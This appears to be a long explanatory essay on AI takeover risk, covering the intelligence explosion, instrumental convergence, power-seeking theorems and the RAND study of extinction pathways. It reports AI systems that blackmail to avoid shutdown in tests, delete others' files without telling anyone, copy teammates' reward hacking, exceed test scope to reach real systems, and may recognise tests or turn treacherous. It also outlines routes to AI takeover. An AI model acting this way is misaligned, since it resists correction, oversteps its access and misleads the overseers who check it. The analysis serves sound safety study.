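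They then ask how much each gain in a model's ability adds to research effort. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many tests, and calculate that each additional point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, or about 9% per point, compounded. Meeting the 15% threshold would have taken roughly a ninefold gain.

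Both figures in this comparison are uncertain. Engineers probably overestimate how much AI helps them, and if the true gain was a doubling, it comes to only about 4% a point. But Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that software efficiency is growing tenfold a year, not threefold. If that estimate is used and their other inputs stay the same, the threshold falls to about 7%, which is below the reported 9%. They think the loop is not yet strong enough but is getting stronger. That seems fair, though somewhat better data could overturn it.

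The speed of AI progress does not settle the matter either. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, treats AI self-improvement as a loop that behaves somewhat like an epidemic. It amplifies itself only if each improvement produces more than one improvement's worth of further progress. More money and chips can make progress fast even when the loop is weak, and a loop that has just become self-amplifying may at first look like ordinary progress. Burtsev also shows that companies that learn from each other could together form a self-amplifying loop even if none of them has one alone.

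### Chips and experiments

However many AI researchers there are, they usually have to train models to find out which of their ideas work. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experiments and other runs that did not directly produce a released model. They also cite evidence that software has improved by about 2.5 times a year for large models and 1.5 times a year for small ones. If the better methods help only at larger scale, software progress could slow down once companies stop adding chips. Eleven of the 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed named computing power as a limit. The Decoder reports that computing power limits the pace even in Anthropic's own scenario of full self-improvement.

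In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) reply that more capable AI would waste fewer experiments because it would start from better hypotheses. More efficient software also makes many experiments cheaper to run. How far better choices of experiment can replace trial and error is an empirical question. Cunningham and colleagues describe one attempt to estimate this, which was inconclusive.

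This is the strongest of the objections. It fits the observation that AI can write nearly all of a company's code without doubling the speed of its research. Hardware is even harder to speed up, because a new chip design needs a factory, and Ord estimates that developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology would take decades. But such a bottleneck limits the speed of progress without setting a level at which it must stop.

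### Ideas that get harder to find

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence. He disputes the claim that their intelligence will then keep growing at an accelerating rate until it exceeds ours by as much as ours exceeds a mouse's. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. Thorstad calls this an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence. As a caution, he cites a 1960 model that extended the accelerating growth of world population and predicted an infinite number of people by 2026.

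Thorstad's main evidence is that research usually gets harder. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs, but by the 2000s it led to less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell by a factor of 18, and chips kept improving at the same rate only because companies put in far more labour and money.

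Genewein and colleagues use the same factor of 18 to reach nearly the opposite conclusion. Training more human researchers takes years and a lot of money, but a company could run about 20 times as many copies of an AI researcher within hours by reassigning its chips, or within weeks by installing new ones. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the total thinking done by AI models grows more than twentyfold a year.

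If chips doubled in performance every two years, they doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while research effort doubled only about four times. In the growth model, that makes l roughly five times b. Had research effort grown in step with chip performance, as it might if AI running on the chips did the research, progress would have accelerated sharply even though ideas were getting harder to find. Thorstad's evidence of falling productivity therefore doesn't rule out such acceleration by itself, because the outcome also depends on how quickly effort grows. For AI software, the ratio of l to b seems to be near one, so Thorstad has a real chance of being right there.

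Thorstad points out that intelligence doubling every two years would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold, which he considers too slow for an intelligence explosion. Even if he is right, twenty years may seem short to someone worried about who will control the world in 2050.

### One quantity or many abilities

Both the equation and Good's argument treat ability as one number, but there is no agreed way to measure it. If machine intelligence had doubled every two years for fifty years, machines would have become 33 million times more intelligent, and Thorstad asks what that could mean. According to an online *Summary* of his paper, he also cites evidence that exponential improvements in hardware have led to only linear gains in performance.

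Whether progress looks linear or exponential depends on the scale used to measure it. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved roughly linearly on the Elo rating scale. But Elo is logarithmic, so the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. This is also a reason not to treat an extrapolated curve on one test as a forecast of intelligence, as some enthusiasts do. A system's average time between mistakes could rise to infinity simply because it had reached 100% accuracy on the tasks tested.

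A more serious worry is that the loop could bring rapid progress in programming and mathematics while other skills lag behind. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help AI improve its own software from the broad ones that matter in the rest of the economy. A computer can check within minutes whether a program runs faster, so AI can practise on millions of such problems. AI has no similar way to check whether it handled a negotiation well or chose a sensible ten-year plan for a hospital. Cunningham and colleagues consider this uneven progress more likely in the near term than acceleration in all skills, but they also note that a narrow system might discover a much better way of learning from few examples, which could then improve all its other skills.

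### What the results of 2026 change

Genewein and colleagues list several recent achievements of AI. OpenAI's system solved a famous open problem by proving that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time under an outside force. The company also produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, and its AI found nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system. These results are strong evidence against the idea that AI trained on human work cannot get beyond what people already know. They also weaken the view that AI can carry out research but not direct it. In 2025, 15 of the 25 researchers Field and colleagues interviewed distinguished having good ideas from carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. Anthropic has since compared Claude with human researchers on decisions about what to do next in AI research.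 Claude models released in 2025 made the better choice half the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026.

The results are much weaker evidence against the objection about chips and experiments, because a proof needs no laboratory and a computer can check it. They also don't measure b, since a company can get more theorems by running more agents, whether or not AI research is getting harder.

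They also leave open whether AI faces what Genewein and colleagues call the "abstraction barrier". Suppose a present-day model were trained on as much text as now, but with only the scientific knowledge of the time before Newton. Genewein and colleagues think it highly improbable that the model would reason its way to general relativity, because it would lack calculus and the concept of universal gravitation. People had posed the problem about fluids, using concepts that people had invented. Solving it took great ability, but it did not require AI to work out from raw observation which concepts to use. Nobody knows whether AI would fail at that, and mathematics is a poor test of it.

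### Superintelligence without an explosion

Machines could become far more capable than people even if the loop never becomes self-sustaining. Genewein and colleagues discuss three other routes: making present systems larger, finding a better kind of AI, and combining many systems into one organisation. They count a system as superintelligent only if, on virtually any task, it reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working for ten years with 2010 technology, and does so in perhaps a tenth of the time.

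Even if AI stopped improving at the level of a competent professional, companies could still run it faster than a person thinks, copy it together with everything it had learned, and share what one copy learned with all the others. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips, higher spending and more efficient software together multiply the useful computing power for AI by about ten a year. After ten more years at that rate, it would be possible to run about ten billion copies for every one running today, which is more than the number of people on Earth. Spending probably cannot keep growing that fast, but better chips and software alone cut the cost of running a given system by a factor of about four a year, or about a million in ten years.

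A large group does not always match one brilliant individual. A thousand average chess players voting on each move would probably still lose to a grandmaster, and copies of one AI system are likely to share its blind spots. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how much near-identical systems gain from working together. However, much of science and engineering is easier to divide into parts than a chess game, and AI systems already outperform the best people at some of those parts. If companies keep investing and nobody stops them, machines that greatly exceed people at most intellectual work seem more likely than not, with or without an explosion. The strength of the loop would mainly affect how long people have to prepare. In the worked cases, a thousandfold improvement takes less than six years with b = 0.8 and about 25 with b = 1.25.

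## Whether such machines would act against human interests

A machine could far exceed people at most intellectual work and still do only what people ask. Forecasts of takeover therefore need a second argument, about what the machine would try to achieve. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom worked out most of it between 2008 and 2014, and it runs roughly like this:

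1. Intelligence does not fix goals, so a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal.
2. Most goals give a capable system reasons to stay switched on, gain resources and prevent changes to its goals.
3. Training does not reliably produce the goals that developers intend.
4. So a very capable system may harm people in pursuit of a goal that nobody meant it to have, without any malice.

A "goal" in this argument does not require feelings. A chess program has the goal of winning in the sense that it picks moves that lead towards checkmate, and picks different ones when the opponent blocks the way. Yudkowsky and Soares would replace the "may" in the argument's conclusion with something close to "certainly will", and much of the dispute is about whether the evidence supports a claim that strong.

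### Intelligence and good intentions

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom gave the name "orthogonality thesis" to the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at finding means to ends. Knowing chemistry, for example, helps a person make medicines or poisons but doesn't determine which they will choose to make.

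Some philosophers, in a tradition that goes back at least to Kant, think a sufficiently rational being would work out what is right and therefore do it, so superintelligence would itself make a machine good. Bostrom replied that his orthogonality thesis concerns motivation, and could be true even if every intelligent being would discover the same moral facts. A machine might write an excellent essay on why cruelty is wrong and have no tendency to avoid it. Nobody has shown that knowing what is right would lead a machine to do it, and such knowledge does not reliably lead people to do it either.

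But the orthogonality thesis is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which are likely. Similarly, the fact that engineers could build a bridge that collapses under a bicycle is no reason to expect the next bridge to do so. The thesis is a reason not to assume that a superintelligent machine would have good goals, but it isn't by itself a reason to expect harmful ones.

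### Counting turtles

Instrumental convergence is the claim that very different final goals lead to the same subgoals. Omohundro argued for it in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), using the example of a chess-playing robot, and Bostrom later listed the subgoals.

Suppose a conservation charity gives a very capable system the goal of counting the turtles on one beach as accurately as possible, every year from now on. The system compares possible actions by how much they would improve the counts.

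- If someone switches the system off, the counts stop. A 10% chance of this each year leaves only a 35% chance of completing ten years of counts, so preventing it would help more than almost any better camera.
- More cameras, computing power and money would all reduce the error a little further, and there is always some error left to reduce.
- The charity might decide to have the system count seabirds instead. That would be bad for the turtle counts, so the system has a reason to prevent the change. It judges a new goal by the goal it has now, which was also the weak point in de Garis's argument about artilects that rewrite their values.
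- People walk on the beach at night, disturb the nests and show up on the cameras as blurred shapes. The counts would be better without them.

The charity never mentioned survival, money or getting rid of people. If the goal were making paper clips or curing a disease, the system would have the same reasons to stay switched on, gather resources and protect its goal.

The example assumes, though, that the goal has no end point, that the system plans years ahead, and that nothing in the goal counts against harming bathers. If the charity asks for a count accurate to within 5% by Friday, the system needs to survive for only a few days and has little use for a fortune. Bostrom argued that even a limited goal could lead to unlimited effort, because a system that maximised its certainty of having reached the goal could always count again. His argument does not apply to a system that stops when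 the result is good enough. Companies are trying to build agents that pursue large goals for long periods, which brings real systems closer to the dangerous version of the example, but most tasks people give agents still have an end.

### LeCun on the drive to dominate

Yann LeCun thinks people who fear that superintelligent machines would act against human interests are confusing intelligence with ambition. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that humans evolved a desire for survival and dominance because their ancestors competed for food, mates and status. LeCun and Zador argued that AI systems, which did not evolve this way, will not have that desire unless somebody builds it in.

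LeCun's argument is a good answer to people who imagine AI as a very clever dictator, but it does not address the turtle counter, which has a reason to survive even though it has no desire to. The computer scientist Stuart Russell raised this objection in a public Facebook exchange with LeCun in 2019. He argued that a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to disable anyone who might switch it off, because it cannot fetch the coffee once it is off. LeCun answered that the reason disappears when the coffee arrives, and that engineers would have to be extraordinarily stupid to give a powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards.

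By that point, LeCun and Russell had moved somewhat closer. LeCun no longer relied on the absence of a built-in drive, and Russell did not claim that a machine with well-chosen objectives would be dangerous. They still disagreed about whether engineers can reliably give the machine the objectives and safeguards they want. LeCun expects engineers to manage this by correcting faults one at a time, as they did with jet engines. That approach works if the faults appear while people can still correct them.

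### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Some researchers have tried to express instrumental convergence mathematically. The best-known result is in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), by Alexander Turner and colleagues. In a simplified example, a machine can either let someone switch it off, which leads to one final outcome, or stay on and choose among nine others. If all ten outcomes are assigned values at random in the same way, being off has the highest value in one case out of ten. In the other nine, the best plan starts with avoiding shutdown. With 99 other outcomes, the best plan starts that way in 99% of cases. The paper proves that in a much wider class of situations with similar symmetries, the best plan for most goals keeps more options open.

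Thorstad argues in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024) that the leading theorems of this kind face five challenges. The toy case shows part of the problem. The 90% comes from counting goals, but training does not pick goals at random. If developers succeed in making "off when told to be off" the outcome with the highest value, the machine will accept shutdown however many alternatives there are.

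"Power" in the theorem also means only the ability to reach many outcomes, which is less than it means in politics. A chess player who brings out the bishops early gains power in this sense. To conclude that a machine would disempower humanity, one has to add that it could take control from people and that doing so would be its best way of keeping options open. The theorem also describes a perfect planner, which no trained network is. Turner has since said publicly that he worries the paper misleads people about real systems.

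The theorems do support the claim that someone who knew only that a machine planned extremely well, and nothing about its goals, should expect it to avoid shutdown. How much that matters depends on how much developers can know about the machine's goals, which depends on how training shapes them.

### What training produces

Misalignment is a difference between the goals a system acts on and those its makers intended. One common form is specification gaming, which Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, describe as technically satisfying the instructions while violating their intention. A related problem arises because training rewards behaviour, and several goals can produce the same behaviour. For example, if people reward a network for answers they find helpful, being helpful and seeming helpful nearly always earn the same reward. When a person cannot check an answer, it can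 seem helpful without being so, and the rewards do little to favour being helpful over seeming helpful.

Some people argue, however, that networks trained on human writing absorb human values from it. The argument has some force. An older worry was that a machine would take an instruction literally because it did not understand what people cared about, but present-day models understand that a turtle count does not justify driving away the bathers. The usual reply is that understanding what people value differs from acting on it. Human writing also contains fraudsters, tyrants and many robots that turn on their makers, so networks could absorb bad values from it too.

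In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic found evidence for both sides of this question when they investigated why the company's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid shutdown. They concluded that safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations and had barely covered situations where the model acts on its own, so the model fell back on what it had learned from text. It treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and did what an AI in such a story might do. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. Training on invented stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the misbehaviour, even though the stories were not about blackmail. Models apparently learn both good and bad characters from human text, and later training has a lot of influence over which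 ones they act out.

### Does good training carry over?

The same researchers tested how well different kinds of training carry over to new situations. They used three fictional scenarios in which an AI agent has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it: blackmailing someone, sabotaging research, or framing someone for a crime. Such scenarios are deliberately extreme. The original blackmail exercise was meant to produce "visceral" results for policymakers, according to a member of Anthropic's alignment team quoted by Willison (2026). The rates are therefore weak evidence of how often a model would blackmail anyone in ordinary use, but they are useful for comparing kinds of training. A token in the table is a word or part of a word.

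| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Average rate of misbehaviour |
| --- | --- |
| None | 22% |
| About 30 million tokens of an AI behaving well in similar scenarios | 15% |
| About 30 million tokens in which the AI also reasons about its ethics | About 3% |
| About 85 million tokens of the same kind | About 1% |
| 3 million tokens of an AI advising people on their own ethical dilemmas | About 1% |

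About ten thousand examples of the right behaviour, in scenarios much like the test, made only a modest difference, and a pessimist can point to the 15%. But the advice data, in which a human faced the dilemma and the AI only talked about it, worked as well as 28 times as much training on lookalike scenarios. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader audit of its behaviour. These results are evidence against the view that training can fix only the cases it covers.

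A model can also score well on a blackmail test without behaving much better elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic did train on scenarios resembling the test, had a blackmail rate near zero, yet it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. In a separate experiment, training on stories and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave, still left a blackmail rate of 19%, down from 65%. Kutasov and colleagues describe the alignment of superintelligent models as an unsolved problem and do not know whether their methods will keep working as models become more capable.

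### Where the near-certainty comes from

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Soares is its president. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) argues that human extinction is "the expected outcome" if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods. The argument rests on four claims: AI will not stop at the human level, a superintelligence would very likely pursue goals, those goals would very likely be wrong, and a superintelligence with wrong goals would be lethal.

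If each of these three claims has a 99% probability, given the ones before it, the chance of catastrophe is about 97%. If the chance of wrong goals is only 50%, the total falls to 49%, and if it is 10%, the total is about 10%. Doubts about lethality would lower the total in the same way, but they concern the physical means of harm, not what the machines would try to do. Few people doubt that companies will build systems that pursue goals, because companies already sell them. Nearly all the certainty about what machines would try to do therefore depends on the claim that training would produce the wrong goals. To support that certainty, it isn't enough for training to be unreliable. Training would have to fail almost every time, and by enough that the machine's goals left no room for people.

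*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* defends this partly by comparing training with evolution. Natural selection favored human ancestors who passed on their genes. It produced creatures that enjoy sex and sweet food, and once they were clever enough, they invented contraception and artificial sweeteners. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly expect an AI's goals to look fine in training, then produce bizarre results once the AI has options that its training never included. They add that most goals a machine could have do not involve flourishing people, and that developers would have to succeed on the first attempt because nobody would be left to fix a failed superintelligence.

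The comparison with evolution shows that this kind of failure can happen, but it is a poor guide to how often. Developers can, to some extent, examine a machine, notice an unwanted preference and change the training, which natural selection could not do with the human taste for sweeteners. Counting the things a machine could want repeats the mistake in the toy theorem, because developers use training to try to produce particular goals. The fall from 22% to about 1% suggests that they can get better at this.

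The point about the first attempt is harder to dismiss, though it doesn't show that the attempt would fail. People landed on the Moon on the first try, but they had tested most of the parts in space and understood the physics far better than anyone understands a trained network. Given how little anyone can check, a substantial chance of failure seems reasonable, but an estimate of 99% seems too high.

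### How present models behave

In December 2026, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published by the security startup Gray Swan, reported how often 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private so that developers cannot train on them. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of files. The agent deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without telling anyone. This is a very mundane case of misalignment, with the same structure as the turtle example.

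OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest, which belongs to one of the strongest models available. So greater ability does not automatically lead to more cheating, and developers' choices probably matter a great deal.

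Kutasov and colleagues report that changes to safety training made Claude Opus 4.5 far safer than Claude Opus 4 in Anthropic's own tests. Opus 4.5 scored 0% for unsafe behaviour in blackmail-type scenarios. The researchers caution that this score on their current tests does not guarantee safe behaviour elsewhere.

Low rates of cheating by single agents may not hold for groups. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat, including 94% of those that saw a cheat accepted. Rejecting the cheat did little to stop others from copying it. When the agents moved to a new problem, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. Tests of one agent at a time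 miss this effect, which is an important gap because the strongest systems increasingly work in large teams.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs of a British government security test, Claude Mythos 5 took actions beyond the test's scope that affected real people and organisations. The testers had turned on internet access, and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off. In four other incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security exercises. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts that found no other case as severe.

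Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to weak operational security, motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. That willingness is a small-scale version of what the four-step argument predicts. The incidents are much weaker evidence that models have lasting goals of their own, because in each case the model was working on a task set by testers.

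### Safe because limited

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that severe hidden misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company had raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

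METR, an organisation that evaluates the abilities and risks of AI models, reviewed this part of Anthropic's report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but removed nothing.

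A model that is safe only because its abilities are limited becomes less safe as it improves. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating research. The same month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that models' ability to automate research was also getting harder to measure. Developers' best reason for confidence is that these abilities are limited, and that could stop being true without their noticing exactly when.

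METR's *Progress Report* (2026) examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that AI agents at these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without people knowing. The word "minimal" matters because starting such a group is much easier than keeping it running while people try to shut it down.

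### Testing systems stronger than any yet built

Tests can show that a particular failure is rare under particular conditions. If a model behaves well in 1,000 independent runs, a tester can be about 95% confident that the true failure rate in such runs is below 0.3%. If the model did ten million similar tasks a day, a failure rate of 0.3% would mean 30,000 failures a day. The calculation also assumes that the real tasks resemble the test, and testers can safely stage very few situations that resemble a real chance to seize power.

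A bigger difficulty is that a model may recognise the test. Anthropic's August report lists as a limitation that models may be aware of being tested more often than the company believes. METR (2026) had already warned, in its review of an earlier report on Claude Opus 4.6, that such awareness might weaken alignment tests. A model that suspects a test is not necessarily hiding anything, but its behaviour is weaker evidence of how it would act when it does not suspect one.

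Passing tests is weaker evidence of good alignment if a badly aligned model can recognise tests and behave well in them. Suppose, for illustration, that a well-aligned model passes a set of tests 95% of the time, and a badly aligned one that cannot recognise tests passes 20% of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds of good alignment by almost five. If the badly aligned model can recognise the tests and also passes 95% of the time, a pass leaves the odds unchanged. Grey and Segerie use the term "treacherous turn" for the case where a system seems aligned in training but shows other priorities once it is deployed and capable enough.

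The good behaviour of present models is some evidence of good alignment, since they would need considerable skill to fake it and they still fail tests in ways that a careful deceiver would avoid. The same behaviour from a much more capable system would be weaker evidence. Critics can fairly complain that the theory is hard to refute if bad behaviour confirms it and good behaviour never counts against it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught models to do well on the published tests.

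How much this matters depends on the speed of progress. If each system is only slightly more capable than the last, developers have a chance of catching one that has begun to conceal its goals before it becomes good at doing so. Anthropic's report lists as a limitation that abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". An intelligence explosion would leave very little time between a system that cannot deceive its testers and one that can.

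## Whether machines could defeat or kill humanity

A machine with harmful goals that had fooled its testers would still have to defeat eight billion people. MIRI, which argues that extinction is nearly certain, addresses this step by claiming that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal. That claim does not distinguish between three possibilities that need very different amounts of evidence: AI could cause a great catastrophe, take lasting control, or kill everyone.

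A great catastrophe is the easiest of these outcomes to believe in, because AI could contribute to one without being superintelligent or having goals of its own. Grey and Segerie put the threshold at harm to roughly a tenth of the world's population, with recovery still possible. A false alarm from an AI system could help to start a nuclear war, for instance, or a terrorist could use AI to make a weapon. However, researchers at RAND, an American institute that studies national security, concluded that AI probably would not trigger a major war directly, because deterrence, institutions and human oversight still restrain leaders.

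### RAND's attempt to find a way

Extinction would be much harder to cause. According to *Extinction of the human species*, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone in every environment where people live, and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or have children.

In 2025 Michael Vermeer, a RAND scientist, worked with an engineer and a mathematician to find out whether AI could cause human extinction. *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, his article in Scientific American, describes the project. The team started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to prove it wrong. They set aside whether AI would want to kill people and asked only whether it could succeed. They worked through three dangers on paper and did not count a disaster as extinction if it left a viable group of survivors.

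| Pathway | Main obstacle | The team's judgement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear war | People are too numerous and too spread out for the world's 12,000 or so warheads, and the fallout and nuclear winter would probably leave survivors | No plausible way to cause extinction |
| Engineered disease | Some communities would isolate themselves, and the attacker would have to reach them too | Unable to say whether extinction was likely, but unable to rule it out |
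| Deliberate heating of the climate | Someone would have to make gases far more potent than carbon dioxide on an industrial scale without anyone stopping it | A true extinction threat, though the team could not say how AI would bring it about |

Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species, so the isolated communities matter. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. To leave fewer than 5,000, it would have to kill all but one person in every 1.6 million.

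The team also listed four things an AI would need to cause human extinction: the objective of doing so, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping it and hiding what it did, and a way to keep running without human maintenance. They concluded that an AI lacking any of the four would fail, but Vermeer finds it plausible that someone could build an AI with all of them, perhaps unintentionally.

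This is less reassuring than the headline finding that extinction would be "very hard". The team's hypothesis is difficult to refute because it includes the word "conclusively", yet they came close to refuting it. RAND's report, as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), calls the climate pathway a "potential falsification". The team also accepts that an attacker might combine several methods, and that a small surviving population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

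RAND's conclusion about nuclear weapons covers only extinction. In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025), the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on such dangers, notes that the RAND team treated two of the three ways AI might lead to the use of nuclear weapons as serious risks. It also objects that an advanced AI would have no reason to limit itself to the three dangers the team studied. The objection is fair, so the study cannot set an upper limit on the risk. But the possibility of a method nobody can describe is also poor evidence that extinction is likely.

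Outside these three scenarios, requiring that the AI aim at extinction seems too strict. People have wiped out many species without meaning to, often by taking over the land they lived on. Machines that covered the world's farmland with power stations could do the same to people. But they would need an enormous industry to do it, and people currently run all the industry that machines depend on.

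### Machines that need people

AI systems run on chips that need electricity and cooling. People mine the metals, repair the power lines, replace the pumps and run the chip factories, which rely on suppliers in many countries. An AI that killed most of humanity would lose these workers. RAND considered an epidemic spread by drones, in which the infrastructure that AI depends on "would almost certainly shut down" once enough people had died, according to the report as quoted by The Sociable. The AI might therefore stop working before it reached the last survivors.

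Losing electricity and cooling would be more urgent than losing chip factories. Electricity and cooling might fail within days, so from the start the system would need robots that could maintain a power supply. If it had them, it might have decades to rebuild the rest. Suppose a tenth of the remaining chips failed every year and nobody made any more. A system that started with a million chips would still have about 350,000 after ten years, and it would take about 44 years to fall to 10,000.

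HLMI could take over this work once there were enough robots, but a superintelligence with no manual skills would still depend on people. AI's successes in mathematics and programming are therefore a poor guide to when this dependence will end. A better guide would be the number of capable robots and whether they can build and repair each other.

Dependence also deters a system only if it plans ahead and has a reason to preserve itself. It might not deter a reckless system, or a person who used AI to kill as many people as possible. Either could cause a catastrophe that destroys the machines as well as humanity.

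### Control first, automation later

The Existential Risk Observatory argues that RAND used the wrong threshold, since an AI could take control without first killing everyone. Conquerors rarely kill everyone in a territory, and instead show enough strength to make resistance seem pointless. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the country's nine million. An AI that took control in a similar way could later kill people by any method and at its own pace.

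An AI in control of a living population could also overcome its dependence on people. It could have them keep the power stations running while they built the robots that would replace them, so its dependence would delay human extinction but not prevent it.

The Dutch example is weaker evidence than the Observatory suggests. The German army was already in the country and could enforce its orders, and it lost control after five years because outside armies defeated it. An AI that controlled the whole world would have no outside armies to fear, but it would have to win everywhere. A ruler who needs people's work is also vulnerable if they refuse. When Dutch railway workers went on strike in September 1944, the occupiers brought in German crews to run the trains they needed, but an AI without robots would have no replacement workers.

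An AI might not need to threaten anyone, though. The Observatory suggests that it could steal money and hire people, or manipulate people's beliefs so thoroughly that they would not resist. Many of those it hired might think they worked for an ordinary company. Real companies also have commercial reasons to automate mines, warehouses and power stations, which would make AI less dependent on human workers even if no AI planned it. Kulveit and colleagues think humans could gradually lose control in this way without any attack.

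Machines' dependence on people is a good reason to doubt forecasts of sudden human extinction in the next few years, but a much weaker reason to doubt forecasts of permanent disempowerment or later extinction.

### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea that great ability would give an AI this kind of control. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they consider it a "normal" technology, comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades while people remained in charge.

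Narayanan and Kapoor's central distinction is between intelligence and power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern people have nearly the same brains as their distant ancestors but are vastly more powerful because they have better knowledge and tools, including AI. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think it is a mistake to compare AI with an unaided person rather than with people who use AI. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people and AI together.

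Narayanan and Kapoor describe a loss of control as taking two steps. AI becomes more capable, and then somebody lets that capability turn into power. Those who fear superintelligence expect the second step to happen anyway and concentrate on giving the AI good goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent the second step with ordinary engineering methods, such as audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs, and limiting each system to the access its task requires.

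They also expect adoption to be slow, which would give people time to put these controls in place. Electricity took nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station to make factories much more productive, because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. The program AlphaZero took only hours of playing against itself to become better at chess than any human, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because they could not safely learn by crashing. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

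This is also Narayanan and Kapoor's answer to the story of a machine that turns the world into paper clips. They argue that a robot told to fetch paper clips as fast as possible might break traffic laws or steal the clips, but its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone gave it control of a factory.

Institutions also provide protection. Companies have often competed by cutting corners on safety, as in meatpacking and steamboats, and regulators have repeatedly stopped them. In self-driving cars, the cautious Waymo outlasted the more aggressive Cruise and Uber's notoriously lax programme. Narayanan and Kapoor want most defences to be outside the AI model, through measures such as email filters, power grid security, and checks on who buys dangerous materials. These would work against both malicious people and misaligned machines.

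Narayanan and Kapoor consider all this the most likely outcome, and they make two predictions whose failure could prove them wrong. They expect AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The second prediction matters here because an AI without robots would have to get people to do its physical work.

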